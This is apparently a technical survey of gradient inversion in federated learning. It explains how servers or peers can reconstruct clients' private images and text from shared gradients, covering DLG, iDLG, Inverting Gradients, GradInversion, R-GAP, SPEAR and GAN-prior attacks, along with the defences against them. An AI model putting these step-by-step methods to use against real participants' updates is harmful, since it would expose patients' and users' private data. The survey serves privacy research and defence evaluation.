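# Learned decoders and gradient matching for recovering data from shared gradients

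## What a shared gradient contains and who can see it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many participants. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model and sends back only that change. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as typed messages and personal photographs. Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems on it, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024).

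Keeping data on a client's device does not by itself keep it private, because an attacker may be able to recover it from the gradient that the client computed on it. This is called gradient inversion. One family of methods, gradient matching, searches for an input whose gradient fits the one received. The other trains a neural network, here called a learned decoder, to estimate the input directly from the gradient. McMahan and colleagues had already noted that an update can never carry more information than the data behind it, and usually carries much less. But they also noted that if a model takes a list of words as its input, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

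### Gradients, batches and updates

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the weights.

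A gradient therefore has one entry for each weight in the model, often far more than there are numbers in the input. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, attacked two image classifiers, one with 270,000 weights and one with 15,000. Each input was a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, so the larger model yields about 88 gradient entries for every unknown pixel value and the smaller one about five. Clients usually send the average of the gradients for several inputs, which has the same number of entries as a single gradient. The number of inputs averaged is the batch size, B. With the smaller model, a batch of five photographs already has about as many unknowns as the gradient has entries. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inverting Gradients* that once the unknowns outnumber the entries, recovery is at least as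 hard as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. Having more entries than unknowns does not guarantee success either, because the gradient depends on the input in a non-linear way.

McMahan and colleagues defined two versions of the protocol. In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient averaged over its local data, and the server combines these in proportion to how much data each client has. In FedAvg, the client takes many training steps and sends the resulting weights, or equivalently the total change. If the client took only one plain gradient step, the server can recover the gradient by dividing the change by the learning rate. After several steps, the server can recover only a sum of gradients, all but the first computed at weights it never saw. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, a client made 20 passes over 600 images in minibatches of 50, for a total of 240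 steps. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research on gradient inversion assumes FedSGD, while real applications typically build on FedAvg.

### Who sees the update

*DisAgg* (2026), a paper on hiding client updates, notes that the server in the basic protocol receives each client's update in clear text. What the server could do with it depends on the assumed attacker. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn the data from what it receives. An example is an intruder who can copy everything that arrives at the server but cannot deploy new code there. Geiping and colleagues allow such an attacker to store and process each user's updates separately, but not to change the architecture or send out weights other than the real model's. When clients train together without a central server, any of them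 can likewise try to recover its neighbours' data from the gradients they exchange, as Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) observed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the paper that started research on gradient matching.

A malicious server also alters the shared model to learn more. It may insert an extra layer, or rescale weights so that one input dominates the averaged gradient. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes, but this holds only for clients that check. Wu and colleagues did not study the malicious server, but they call it a realistic threat.

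Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol built on masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 5 and 7 and do all arithmetic modulo 100. They secretly agree on the mask 40, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 45 and 67, neither of which reveals the original number on its own, and their sum modulo 100 is 12, the correct total. In the full protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask as long as the update. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so each client also distributes pieces of its secrets among the others, who can jointly rebuild the missing masks. A second mask protects a client's update if it arrives late or if the server falsely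 reports the client as gone, because honest clients release pieces of only one of the two masks.

Against an honest-but-curious server, secure aggregation effectively enlarges the batch. If 100 clients each average over eight images, the server has one gradient for 800 images and cannot attribute any of them to a client. Google's system paper *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reported a practical limit of hundreds of users per group, because the server's computation grew with the square of their number. Daly and colleagues report a later algorithm that handles thousands per round. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of threat models, describes how a malicious server can get around the protection by tampering with the model to isolate one data point's gradient inside the aggregate.

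### Reading an input off a linear layer

In one common kind of layer the input can be had by simple division. A linear layer, also called fully connected, consists of neurons that each multiply the entries of the input by weights, add up the products and add one more adjustable number, the bias:

z = w · x + b

Let δ, the neuron's error signal, be the rate at which the loss changes with z. If the weight on the third entry of x rises slightly, z changes by that amount times the third entry, and the loss changes by δ times the change in z. The gradient for the weights is therefore δx. Changing the bias changes z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, and the same input can be recovered this way from every neuron whose error signal is not zero. Zhu and Blaschko (2020) set out this identity in *R-GAP* and credit it to a 2018 paper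 by Phong and colleagues.

If a neuron has the input (2, −1, 3) and an error signal of 0.5, the client sends the weight gradient (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input, (2, −1, 3). Suppose the batch also contains a second input, (0, 4, 1), with an error signal of −0.25 at the same neuron.

| | Error signal = bias gradient | Weight gradient | Ratio |
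|---|---|---|---|
| First input (2, −1, 3) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | (2, −1, 3) |
| Second input (0, 4, 1) | −0.25 | (0, −1, −0.25) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Sum, as the server receives it | 0.25 | (1, −1.5, 1.25) | (4, −6, 5) |

The server sees only the last row, and (4, −6, 5) is neither input. Averaging instead of summing would halve both gradients and leave the ratio unchanged. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the ratio is always a combination of the inputs whose coefficients add up to 1. Here it is twice the first input minus the second. Because coefficients can be negative, the ratio need not lie between the inputs. Without the coefficients, the server cannot recover the inputs from one neuron.

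Many neurons together can be enough to separate the inputs. Each neuron's sum mixes the same B inputs with different coefficients, and many of those coefficients are zero in a common type of network, where a function called ReLU follows the linear layer. ReLU keeps positive values of z and replaces negative ones with zero, so an input that makes z negative at a neuron has no error signal there and drops out of that neuron's sum. *SPEAR* (2024) uses the pattern of zeros to test candidate ways of separating the inputs. It was the first method to let an honest-but-curious server recover whole batches exactly, up to about 25 photographs in around a minute, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with B.

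Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover more inputs by subtracting the contributions of those already recovered. Suppose another neuron responds only to (2, −1, 3), so division there gives this input exactly. The attacker has the model and can infer the input's label, so it can compute what the input contributed to the rest of the gradient. Subtracting (1, −0.5, 1.5) and 0.5 from the sums in the table leaves (0, −1, −0.25) and −0.25, and dividing the former by the latter gives the second input. By repeating this step, they recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without tampering with the model.

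These results require the data to enter through a linear layer with ReLU, and image classifiers rarely begin that way. Most start with convolutions, which apply the same few weights at every position of the image, so even a single image's gradient is a sum over positions. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then yields at best the input to a later linear layer, which is a processed summary of the image. The division also doesn't work directly if the layer has no bias, although the weight gradient is still a multiple of the input, with only the scale and sign unknown. Gradient matching and learned decoders are attempts to recover data without such a first layer.

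### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers compare a reconstruction with the true image using four measures. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values, and lower is better. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher is better:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the largest possible pixel value. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 10 · log₁₀(100), or 20 decibels. This is a typical error of a tenth of the full range, or about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Every tenfold cut in MSE adds 10 decibels. The conversion works for a single image, but converting the mean MSE of several images doesn't give their mean PSNR. For example, two images with MSEs of 0.1 and 0.001 have PSNRs of 10 and 30 decibels, which average to 20, but their mean MSE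 converts to about 13.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images in brightness, contrast and pattern, and reaches 1 when the images are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, so a lower score means the images are more similar. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that such distances agree with human judgements of similarity much better than PSNR or SSIM do.

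Judging reconstructions by pixel error or by how they look can lead to different conclusions. When Geiping and colleagues attacked the same architecture before and after training, the mean PSNR was 19.8 decibels on the untrained network and 14.0 on the trained one, yet the images from the trained network looked better. Neither kind of measure is enough alone to assess privacy, because a blurred face may have low pixel error without identifying anyone, and a sharp face may belong to someone else.

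### Three ways to degrade a gradient

Clients can also alter the gradient before sending it. Wu and colleagues tested three such defences, and the single-input example above shows how each affects the division.

- **Sign compression** keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The weight gradient becomes (1, −1, 1) and the bias gradient 1, so the division returns the signs of the input and loses the sizes.
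- **Gradient pruning** keeps the entries that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. At a pruning rate of 0.99, one entry in a hundred survives. If the client in the example keeps two of its four entries, 1 and 1.5, the bias gradient is gone and there is nothing to divide by.
- **Gaussian noise** adds to every entry a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An error of 0.1 in the bias gradient alone turns the recovered input into roughly (1.67, −0.83, 2.5).

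Signs and pruning began as ways to save bandwidth, and neither comes with a proof of privacy, but adding noise can provide one through differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (unrelated to the error signal). The smaller ε is, the less anyone who sees the result can learn about whether that person's data was included.

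Who adds the noise matters as much as the amount. Daly and colleagues report that Google launched more than thirty keyboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, using a scheme in which the server adds noise to the aggregated updates. This guarantee limits what people who later obtain the model can learn about the training data, but it assumes an honest server and gives no protection against one that inspects the updates before adding the noise. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, each client adds noise to its own gradient, so the guarantee applies to the server too, but the model loses more accuracy for the same ε.

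### What is in dispute

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated leakage by testing defences only against gradient matching. An attacker with similar data of its own, called auxiliary data, can apply the defence to that data and train a decoder on the altered gradients. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, rate gradient matching the most practical attack, despite its unsatisfactory results, because it needs only what the server already has. They consider the need for auxiliary data a serious limitation of decoders. It therefore remains open whether gradient matching or a learned decoder is the better measure of how much a gradient leaks.

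Researchers disagree about whether either matters in deployed systems. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that recovering images by gradient matching "appears improbable" in modern configurations, even at a batch size of one. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi conclude from their 128-image batches that the field has underestimated the leakage. These findings are compatible because the first concerns current image architectures and the second concerns networks with a linear first layer. Valadi and colleagues also exclude attacks with learned priors from their conclusion, so it does not settle whether decoders can recover images in modern configurations.

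Decisions about federated learning already depend on what a shared gradient can reveal. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator found that gradient inversion could expose patient information, and the project ended without an extension. Google has moved its keyboard training to a design that leaves no client gradient to invert. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that phones now upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs inside protected server hardware can decrypt. That system's privacy depends on the hardware and the published programs. Gradient inversion remains relevant to federations that still exchange updates.

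## Gradient matching, the search for an input that fits the gradient

In gradient matching, the attacker starts with a random input, computes the gradient the client would have sent if it had held that input, and repeatedly adjusts the input until this gradient agrees with the one received. The attacker needs the model's architecture, its current weights, the loss function and the client's gradient, all of which an honest-but-curious server already has. The attacker doesn't have to collect data similar to the client's or train anything in advance, so attacking hospital scans takes no more preparation than attacking ordinary photographs.

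The same procedure works on any model the attacker can run and differentiate. If a client takes several training steps before reporting, the attacker can simulate those steps and match the total change, as Geiping and colleagues did. The attacker can also partly check the result. The true input reproduces an exact gradient perfectly, so a mismatch left at the end means the reconstruction is still wrong somewhere. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) concludes that because the true input always minimises the mismatch, defenders should assume an attacker will find it, even if today's search methods often fail.

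### Deep Leakage from Gradients

Zhu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019, and later papers call it DLG. It runs as follows:

1. Draw a trial input x′ and a trial label y′ at random. The label is a list of numbers, one per class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. The search can then shift the label gradually instead of jumping between classes.
2. Run the shared model on the trial pair and compute the gradient g′ of the loss with respect to the weights.
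3. Measure the squared distance between g′ and the client's gradient g, summed over all weights: D = ‖g′ − g‖².
4. Compute how D changes with each pixel of x′ and each entry of y′, and move both so as to reduce D.
5. Return to step 2 with the new pair.

DLG holds the weights fixed and changes the data, the reverse of ordinary training. Step 4 requires second derivatives of the loss, because D depends on the pixels only through g′, which is itself a derivative with respect to the weights. Standard machine-learning software can compute these, but ReLU causes problems because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. They also removed strides, the settings that make a convolution skip positions.

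The updates used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of D from its recent steps and uses the estimate to choose the next one. It ran for 1,200 iterations per image. Batches were harder to recover because the average gradient does not depend on the order of the images. Eight images have 40,320 possible orders that fit equally well, and the plain algorithm converged too slowly. Updating one image at a time instead of the whole batch solved this.

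Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces. Its mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack that used an image generator. Digits on a plain background were easiest to recover, and faces took the most iterations. The attack also recovered sentences from a language model's gradients.

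These results came from favourable conditions. DLG worked for at most eight images, each no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and pruning more than about 20 percent of the gradient's entries made the images unrecognisable. All of Zhu and colleagues' experiments used random, untrained weights, although they wrote that the attack can happen at any time during training. They reported using a 56-layer network, but Geiping and colleagues found tangible results only for a four-layer network.

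### Why the search can end in the wrong place

A model with a single weight is enough to show two ways gradient matching fails. The model outputs wx, with w = 1 and a target of 0, and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient with respect to w is x². A client whose input is 2 sends the gradient 4, and the attacker minimises (x² − 4)².

The slope of this objective is 4x(x² − 4). At x = 1 the slope is −12, so the attacker increases x. With a learning rate of 0.03, the trial input moves from 1 to 1.36, 1.71, 1.93 and 1.99, and settles at 2. From −1 it takes the same steps in the negative direction and settles at −2, which fits the gradient just as well. From 0 it does not move, because the slope there is zero.

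The attacker can see that the search from 0 has failed, because the mismatch is still 16. If a search ends at −2, the mismatch is zero, so the attacker cannot tell that the input is wrong. A better optimiser would not help, because 2 and −2 produce the same gradient.

If the model also has a bias b, currently 0, it outputs wx + b. The bias gradient equals the error, which is x, so the client sends 4 for the weight and 2 for the bias. Only x = 2 fits both numbers, and the objective becomes (x² − 4)² + (x − 2)².

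| Starting point | End point and mismatch, weight gradient only | End point and mismatch, weight and bias gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, mismatch 0 | 2, mismatch 0 |
| 0 | 0, mismatch 16 | 2, mismatch 0 |
| −1 | −2, mismatch 0 | −1.71, mismatch 14.9 |

The extra entry has removed the false solution, but a search from −1 still gets stuck at about −1.71, where a small step in either direction makes the fit worse. In this case the attacker can notice the failure and start again from another point.

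Zhu and Blaschko found false solutions in image classifiers too, and called them twin data. Consider a two-class ReLU classifier without biases, whose loss is log(1 + e^−μ), where μ is a score that is positive when the classification is right. Multiplying the image by a positive constant multiplies the input of every layer and the score by the same constant. It also changes the error signal, because the classifier becomes more or less certain. The two effects cancel if μ/(1 + e^μ) is the same for the original and scaled images. Scores of 2 and 0.74 both give about 0.238, so if an image scores 2, a copy with every pixel multiplied by 0.37 has the same gradient. When Zhu and Blaschko started DLG close to a twin, it converged to the twin. They think this partly explains why DLG is so sensitive to its starting point, particularly once the network has been partly trained.

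A small mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing attacks generally cannot certify a reconstruction without prior knowledge of the data. An attacker can judge whether a recovered photograph is plausible, but a wrong row of medical measurements may look as good as a right one. The paper describes one earlier remedy for such tables, which repeats the search ten to thirty times and treats the entries on which the runs agree most as the most reliable. This takes much more computation, and agreement is only a heuristic because several runs can settle on the same false solution.

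### The successors of 2020 and 2021

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) removed the label from the search in *iDLG*. They noticed that DLG often settled on a wrong label, and that the attacker can read the right one directly from the gradient. Suppose a classifier assigns three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second class is correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss's derivative with respect to each class score is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, which gives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. The last layer's weight gradient for a class is this derivative multiplied by the layer's inputs, which cannot be negative after ReLU or sigmoid, so only the correct class has negative entries.

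In 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, this rule always found the correct label, while DLG found it in 79 to 90 percent. Fixing the label also made the search for the image more stable. The rule holds at any stage of training, but Zhao and colleagues' version needs a separate gradient for each example.

Geiping and colleagues then changed the objective and the optimiser in *Inverting Gradients*, to attack deeper networks with ReLU and trained weights. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries information about the content. They therefore compared only directions:

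minimise 1 − cos(g′, g) + α · TV(x′)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Ignoring length would make recovery impossible in the one-weight example, where every input except 0 gives a positive gradient and so matches perfectly. In a gradient with thousands of entries, it discards only one number. TV is the total variation, a sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets its weight. This term discourages speckled images, so it adds a small assumption about what pictures look like but needs no auxiliary data.

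They also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each pixel from running averages of past slopes, and gave it only the signs of the slopes. L-BFGS works poorly with ReLU because it in effect has to approximate third derivatives. The table shows the mean PSNR in decibels over 100 small photographs, with L-BFGS allowed 16 restarts per image.

| Attacked network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance with Adam |
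|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small sigmoid network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older method was far better on the network for which Zhu and colleagues had designed it, and worse everywhere else. In a further test on ten images and a trained ResNet, replacing L-BFGS mattered most. The full method reached 20.1 decibels. Restoring L-BFGS reduced this to 5.1 and restoring the squared distance reduced it to 15.1, while dropping the total variation term lowered it by only 0.2. Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable photographs of ImageNet size through a trained 152-layer network. The results varied greatly between pictures. The attack recovered much of two photographs of fish but almost nothing of one of a black swan.

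Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) moved on to batches of such photographs in *See through Gradients*, with a method named GradInversion. To find the labels, they took the most negative gradient entry for each class in the last layer, then chose the classes with the lowest values, as many as there were images. These choices were right for about 98 percent of labels even at a batch size of 96, when no two images shared a label.

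GradInversion also uses the network's batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. A penalty in the objective pushes the trial batch's feature means and variances towards those of the real batch, so the search favours images that produce realistic features throughout the network.

The other addition corrects for differences in position. Convolutional networks respond similarly to an object wherever it appears, so separate runs tend to recover the right object in slightly different places. Yin and colleagues ran eight searches at once, aligned and averaged their images, and penalised each image's distance from the average. This helps with photographs because the recovered images scatter around the true one. It would be useless in the one-dimensional example, because the average of 2 and −2 is 0.

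They compared the methods on batches of eight photographs and a trained 50-layer network:

| Attack | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the starting point | 10.0 | 1.351 |
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | 10.3 | 1.319 |
| Inverting Gradients | 11.7 | 0.749 |
| GradInversion, averages stored in the network | 11.2 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, exact statistics of the batch | 12.9 | 0.484 |

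The best result depends on the client sending the exact means and variances of its batch along with the gradient. Some distributed training systems require these statistics, but a client can often withhold them. Using the long-run averages stored in the network instead, GradInversion did slightly worse than Inverting Gradients on pixel error but better on perceptual similarity. A score of 12.9 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of more than a fifth of the full range, although Yin and colleagues describe the recovery as high-fidelity. The recovered images only resemble the originals, but a resemblance can be enough to identify a picture. At a batch size of 48, the reconstruction's closest match in the dataset was the true original for about 28 percent of images.

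### Gradient matching by 2026

Researchers now use DLG and iDLG mainly as baselines, but newer attacks still use the cosine objective from Inverting Gradients. Some of these attacks weight layers differently when comparing gradients, and others restrict the search with a pretrained image generator. Researchers have also reconsidered the gradient's length, which the cosine ignores. Yin and colleagues had found that a distance sensitive to length worked better than the cosine, contrary to the ablation by Geiping and colleagues.

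Zhu, Yang and colleagues use both measures in sequence in *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026). Their first stage matches directions, emphasising entries where the client's gradient is not zero. The second stage keeps the directions aligned and also reduces the difference in each entry. Each difference is divided by 1 plus that entry's size so that a few large entries do not dominate. They assume the attacker has no auxiliary data or batch-normalisation statistics.

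The reason for this order is that cosine matching was still sensitive to how the server draws the model's initial random weights. Across three common ways of drawing them, the PSNR of Inverting Gradients on small photographs ranged from 22.7 to 37.9 decibels. Quality fell as the share of zeros in the gradient rose, and fell more steeply for iDLG, which also compares the gradients' lengths. Zhu, Yang and colleagues call these zeros the primary source of the instability, but their evidence is a moderate correlation (−0.48 on small photographs and −0.68 on faces), which does not establish the cause.

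With the least favourable initial weights and one image per gradient, the new attack scored 47.7 decibels on small photographs, against 25.5 for the best of six older attacks. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 1 and 14 brightness steps out of 255. On ImageNet photographs the scores were 20.5 and 15.6 decibels. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, which ran for up to 30,000 iterations in each of its two stages, while the others had 30,000 in total. Averaged over four ways of setting the initial weights, it scored 41.4 decibels on small photographs, against 32.9 for Inverting Gradients. Its lead over the best rival shrank at batch sizes of 16 and above. Even so, the results show that much of the earlier failure on single images came from the search and not from a lack of information in the gradient.

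### When the gradient determines the input

Comparing the number of gradient entries with the number of unknowns gives only a rough test of whether the inputs can be recovered. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) counts each label as an unknown too, so full recovery of B inputs with d numbers each requires at least B(d + 1) entries. Even more entries than unknowns may not be enough, partly because extra equations from late layers may not make up for a shortage in the layers closest to the image.

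Zhu and Blaschko's attack, R-GAP, takes the layers one at a time. It replaces the search with linear equations and works backwards from the output to the image. Suppose the attacker has already worked out a layer's outputs z and error signals. Two sets of equations then constrain the layer's input x:

Wx = z (one equation per output)

Kx = ∇W (one equation per weight)

In the first set, W holds the layer's weights, which the attacker knows. In the second, ∇W is the layer's part of the received gradient, and K is a matrix built from the error signals. Solving both sets together gives x, which is also the preceding layer's output after its activation function, so the attacker undoes that function and repeats the procedure. Leaky ReLU is easy to undo because it shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. With ordinary ReLU, the attacker loses an equation for every zero. To begin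 at the output, the attacker multiplies the last layer's weights by their gradients and adds up the products, which reveals the score μ except for the ambiguity that produces twins.

The equations have a single solution if the number of independent equations, called the rank, equals the number of entries in x. Chen and Campbell (2022) give two examples in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*. Each network they attacked had one convolutional layer with six filters, followed by a fully connected layer. The input was a colour image with 3,072 unknown values.

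One network applied filters of 3 by 3 pixels at every position. Its convolution had 5,400 outputs and 162 weights, which gave enough equations to determine the image, and R-GAP recovered it with a mean squared error of 0.0000. The other network applied filters of 4 by 4 pixels at every second position and had 1,350 outputs and 288 weights. Of the resulting 1,638 equations, 1,602 were independent, so the image could vary in 1,470 independent ways and still satisfy them all. R-GAP's error rose to 0.0346.

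When many solutions remain, R-GAP picks the one with the smallest overall magnitude, which may not resemble the true image. Chen and Campbell used gradient matching to choose a better one, which cut the error on the second network to 0.0051. On the first network, where there were no other solutions to choose from, their correction raised the error slightly, to 0.0008. Cosine matching without the linear equations did much worse on both networks, with errors of 0.23 and 0.33. These figures are averages over only two images, but they show that gradient matching and the linear equations can complement each other.

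Rank can also be used to estimate an architecture's risk before anyone attacks it. Zhu and Blaschko's index counts the equations missing at the worst layer, after accounting for constraints from earlier layers. Two networks with a surplus of equations gave reconstruction errors below 0.0003, and three with a shortage gave errors between 0.013 and 0.063. The number of weights was a poor guide by comparison. Zhu and Blaschko also tested the index on the skip connections of an 18-layer ResNet, which carry a block's input around the block. Removing one at a point the index marked as critical nearly tripled the error of the Inverting Gradients attack without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

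Such predictions are only approximate. Chen and Campbell proposed a score that adds up the shortages at all layers and gives early layers more weight. Yet their attack had a smaller error on a four-layer network with a total shortage of 6,211 (0.014) than on another with a total shortage of 2,772 (0.061). Rank also doesn't measure how much small errors grow as the attacker works back through the layers.

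A failed gradient-matching attack is weak evidence that a gradient is safe, as a comparison of R-GAP and DLG on one small network shows. With leaky ReLU, R-GAP recovered the images with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradients determined them. DLG stopped at an error of 0.052, even when given the correct labels. With sigmoid, DLG converged almost exactly, and R-GAP did worse because its numerical errors built up from layer to layer.

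Chen and Campbell's method and R-GAP handle only one image at a time, because an averaged gradient does not show how much each image contributed to an equation. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) continues this line of work for single examples. Its attack recovers the input of the first fully connected layer, then works back through the convolutions.

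When a batch of B inputs enters through a linear layer, algebra can still narrow the search. The weight gradient is a product of two matrices, one holding the B error signals and the other the B inputs. *SPEAR* starts from an arbitrary factorisation of the same size, which leaves only a B-by-B matrix to find. For five small colour photographs, that means 25 unknowns instead of 15,360. Bouros and Liavas use the related fact that the ratios of weight to bias gradients lie in the same flat subspace as the inputs. With at least B usable neurons and suitable rank conditions, an attacker can estimate that subspace and confine the inversion to it. Bouros and Liavas also adapt the method to convolutional networks.

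## Gradient matching with a pretrained image generator

Linear algebra narrows the search by using the structure of the attacked network. An attacker can also narrow it by using knowledge of what the client's data look like. Total variation does this only weakly, because most smooth images don't look like photographs. A pretrained image generator narrows the search much more, because the attacker searches only the images it can produce for one whose gradient matches the shared gradient.

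The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN). Two networks train against each other, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. After training, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image. The attacker can then search over codes instead of pixels:

Pixels: minimise over x′ the mismatch D(∇L(x′), g) + R(x′)

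Latent code: minimise over z the mismatch D(∇L(G(z)), g) + R(z)

Here g is again the client's gradient, ∇L(x′) is the trial image's gradient, and D is the squared or cosine distance. In the first case, R is a penalty such as total variation, and in the second, it discourages codes unlike those used in the generator's training. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608 numbers, while the code of StyleGAN, a widely used generator, has 8,192.

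In the earlier one-weight example, the inputs 2 and −2 both gave the gradient 4. A generator that produces only positive numbers, such as G(z) = e^z, rules out −2, so the search ends at 2. But if the client held −2, the search would still end at 2, again with a mismatch of zero. Using this generator means assuming that the input is positive, and the search recovers the correct input only if that assumption is true.

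Although this attack includes a trained network, it is still gradient matching. For each trial code, the attacker runs the generator, runs the shared model on the resulting image, compares the image's gradient with the client's, and adjusts the code. The generator never receives the client's gradient, whereas a learned decoder takes it as input and outputs an estimate in one forward pass. Training a generator requires only images, so an attacker can download one and use it against any shared model, while training a decoder requires images paired with the gradients that a particular model produces for them. With either network, a convincing picture may come mostly from the training data, which researchers can check by replacing the client's gradient with noise.

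### Adjusting the code, then the generator

*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-stage search called GIAS, which some later papers call GI-GIP. The first stage adjusts one latent code per image while keeping the generator fixed. This quickly gives a plausible picture but then stalls, because no generator can produce every photograph exactly. The second stage fixes the codes and adjusts the generator's weights, using a separate copy of the generator for each image, so that the output can move beyond the generator's original range. Adjusting the weights first, or both together, would lose the advantage of the smaller search space. Wu and colleagues used GIAS as a baseline for their learned decoder.

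The main test used batches of four ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and an untrained 18-layer ResNet. The generator had also been trained on ImageNet, and the attacker knew the labels.

| What the search adjusts | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, as in Inverting Gradients | 13.8 | 0.438 |
| Latent code only | 14.3 | 0.323 |
| Weights of an untrained generator | 14.7 | 0.512 |
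| Latent code, then weights (GIAS) | 15.6 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with the batch's exact statistics | 15.5 | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with the batch's exact statistics | 16.3 | 0.286 |

General knowledge of photographs thus helped about as much as the exact batch statistics that GradInversion uses. Pixel accuracy improved only modestly, with the typical error falling from about a fifth of the full brightness range to a sixth.

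Jeon and colleagues also prove that if the generator can come close to the true image, the best latent code gives a result close to it. The proof assumes that only the true image minimises the mismatch, so it does not cover the ambiguity that motivates using a generator. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that this assumption can fail. They attacked vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, so clients send far fewer gradient entries. GIAS returned images with patches in the wrong places, and different starting points gave different arrangements.

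GIAS reached 15.8 decibels on single small photographs, and 25.9 when the server prescribed a model with trainable position markers in every layer. The gradients of these markers show where each patch belongs. Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it sets the architecture before training begins, but it is a stronger attacker than the one Geiping and colleagues assumed.

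The generator must also suit the data. When Jeon and colleagues attacked face images with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the search over latent codes failed completely. They therefore tried to train a generator using only gradients. They gave one shared generator random weights, then repeatedly found codes that fitted several clients' gradients and adjusted the generator to fit them all better. With gradients from 200 clients over four rounds, the generator began to produce recognisable faces of 32 by 32 pixels. GIAS worked better with this generator than with the CIFAR-10 one. An attacker without auxiliary data can therefore obtain a prior, at least for small images of one kind.

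### Copying the client's defence

If the client alters its gradient before sending it, even the true image no longer fits exactly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, apply the same alteration to every trial gradient:

minimise over z the mismatch D(T(∇L(G(z))), g) + R(z)

T is the attacker's estimate of the defence. If the client prunes its gradient, the attacker measures the share of non-zero entries in each layer and prunes the trial gradient to match. If the client limits the gradient's length, the attacker infers the limit from the length of the gradient it receives. If the client adds random noise, the attacker cannot reproduce it, so the method relies on the generator alone to counter it.

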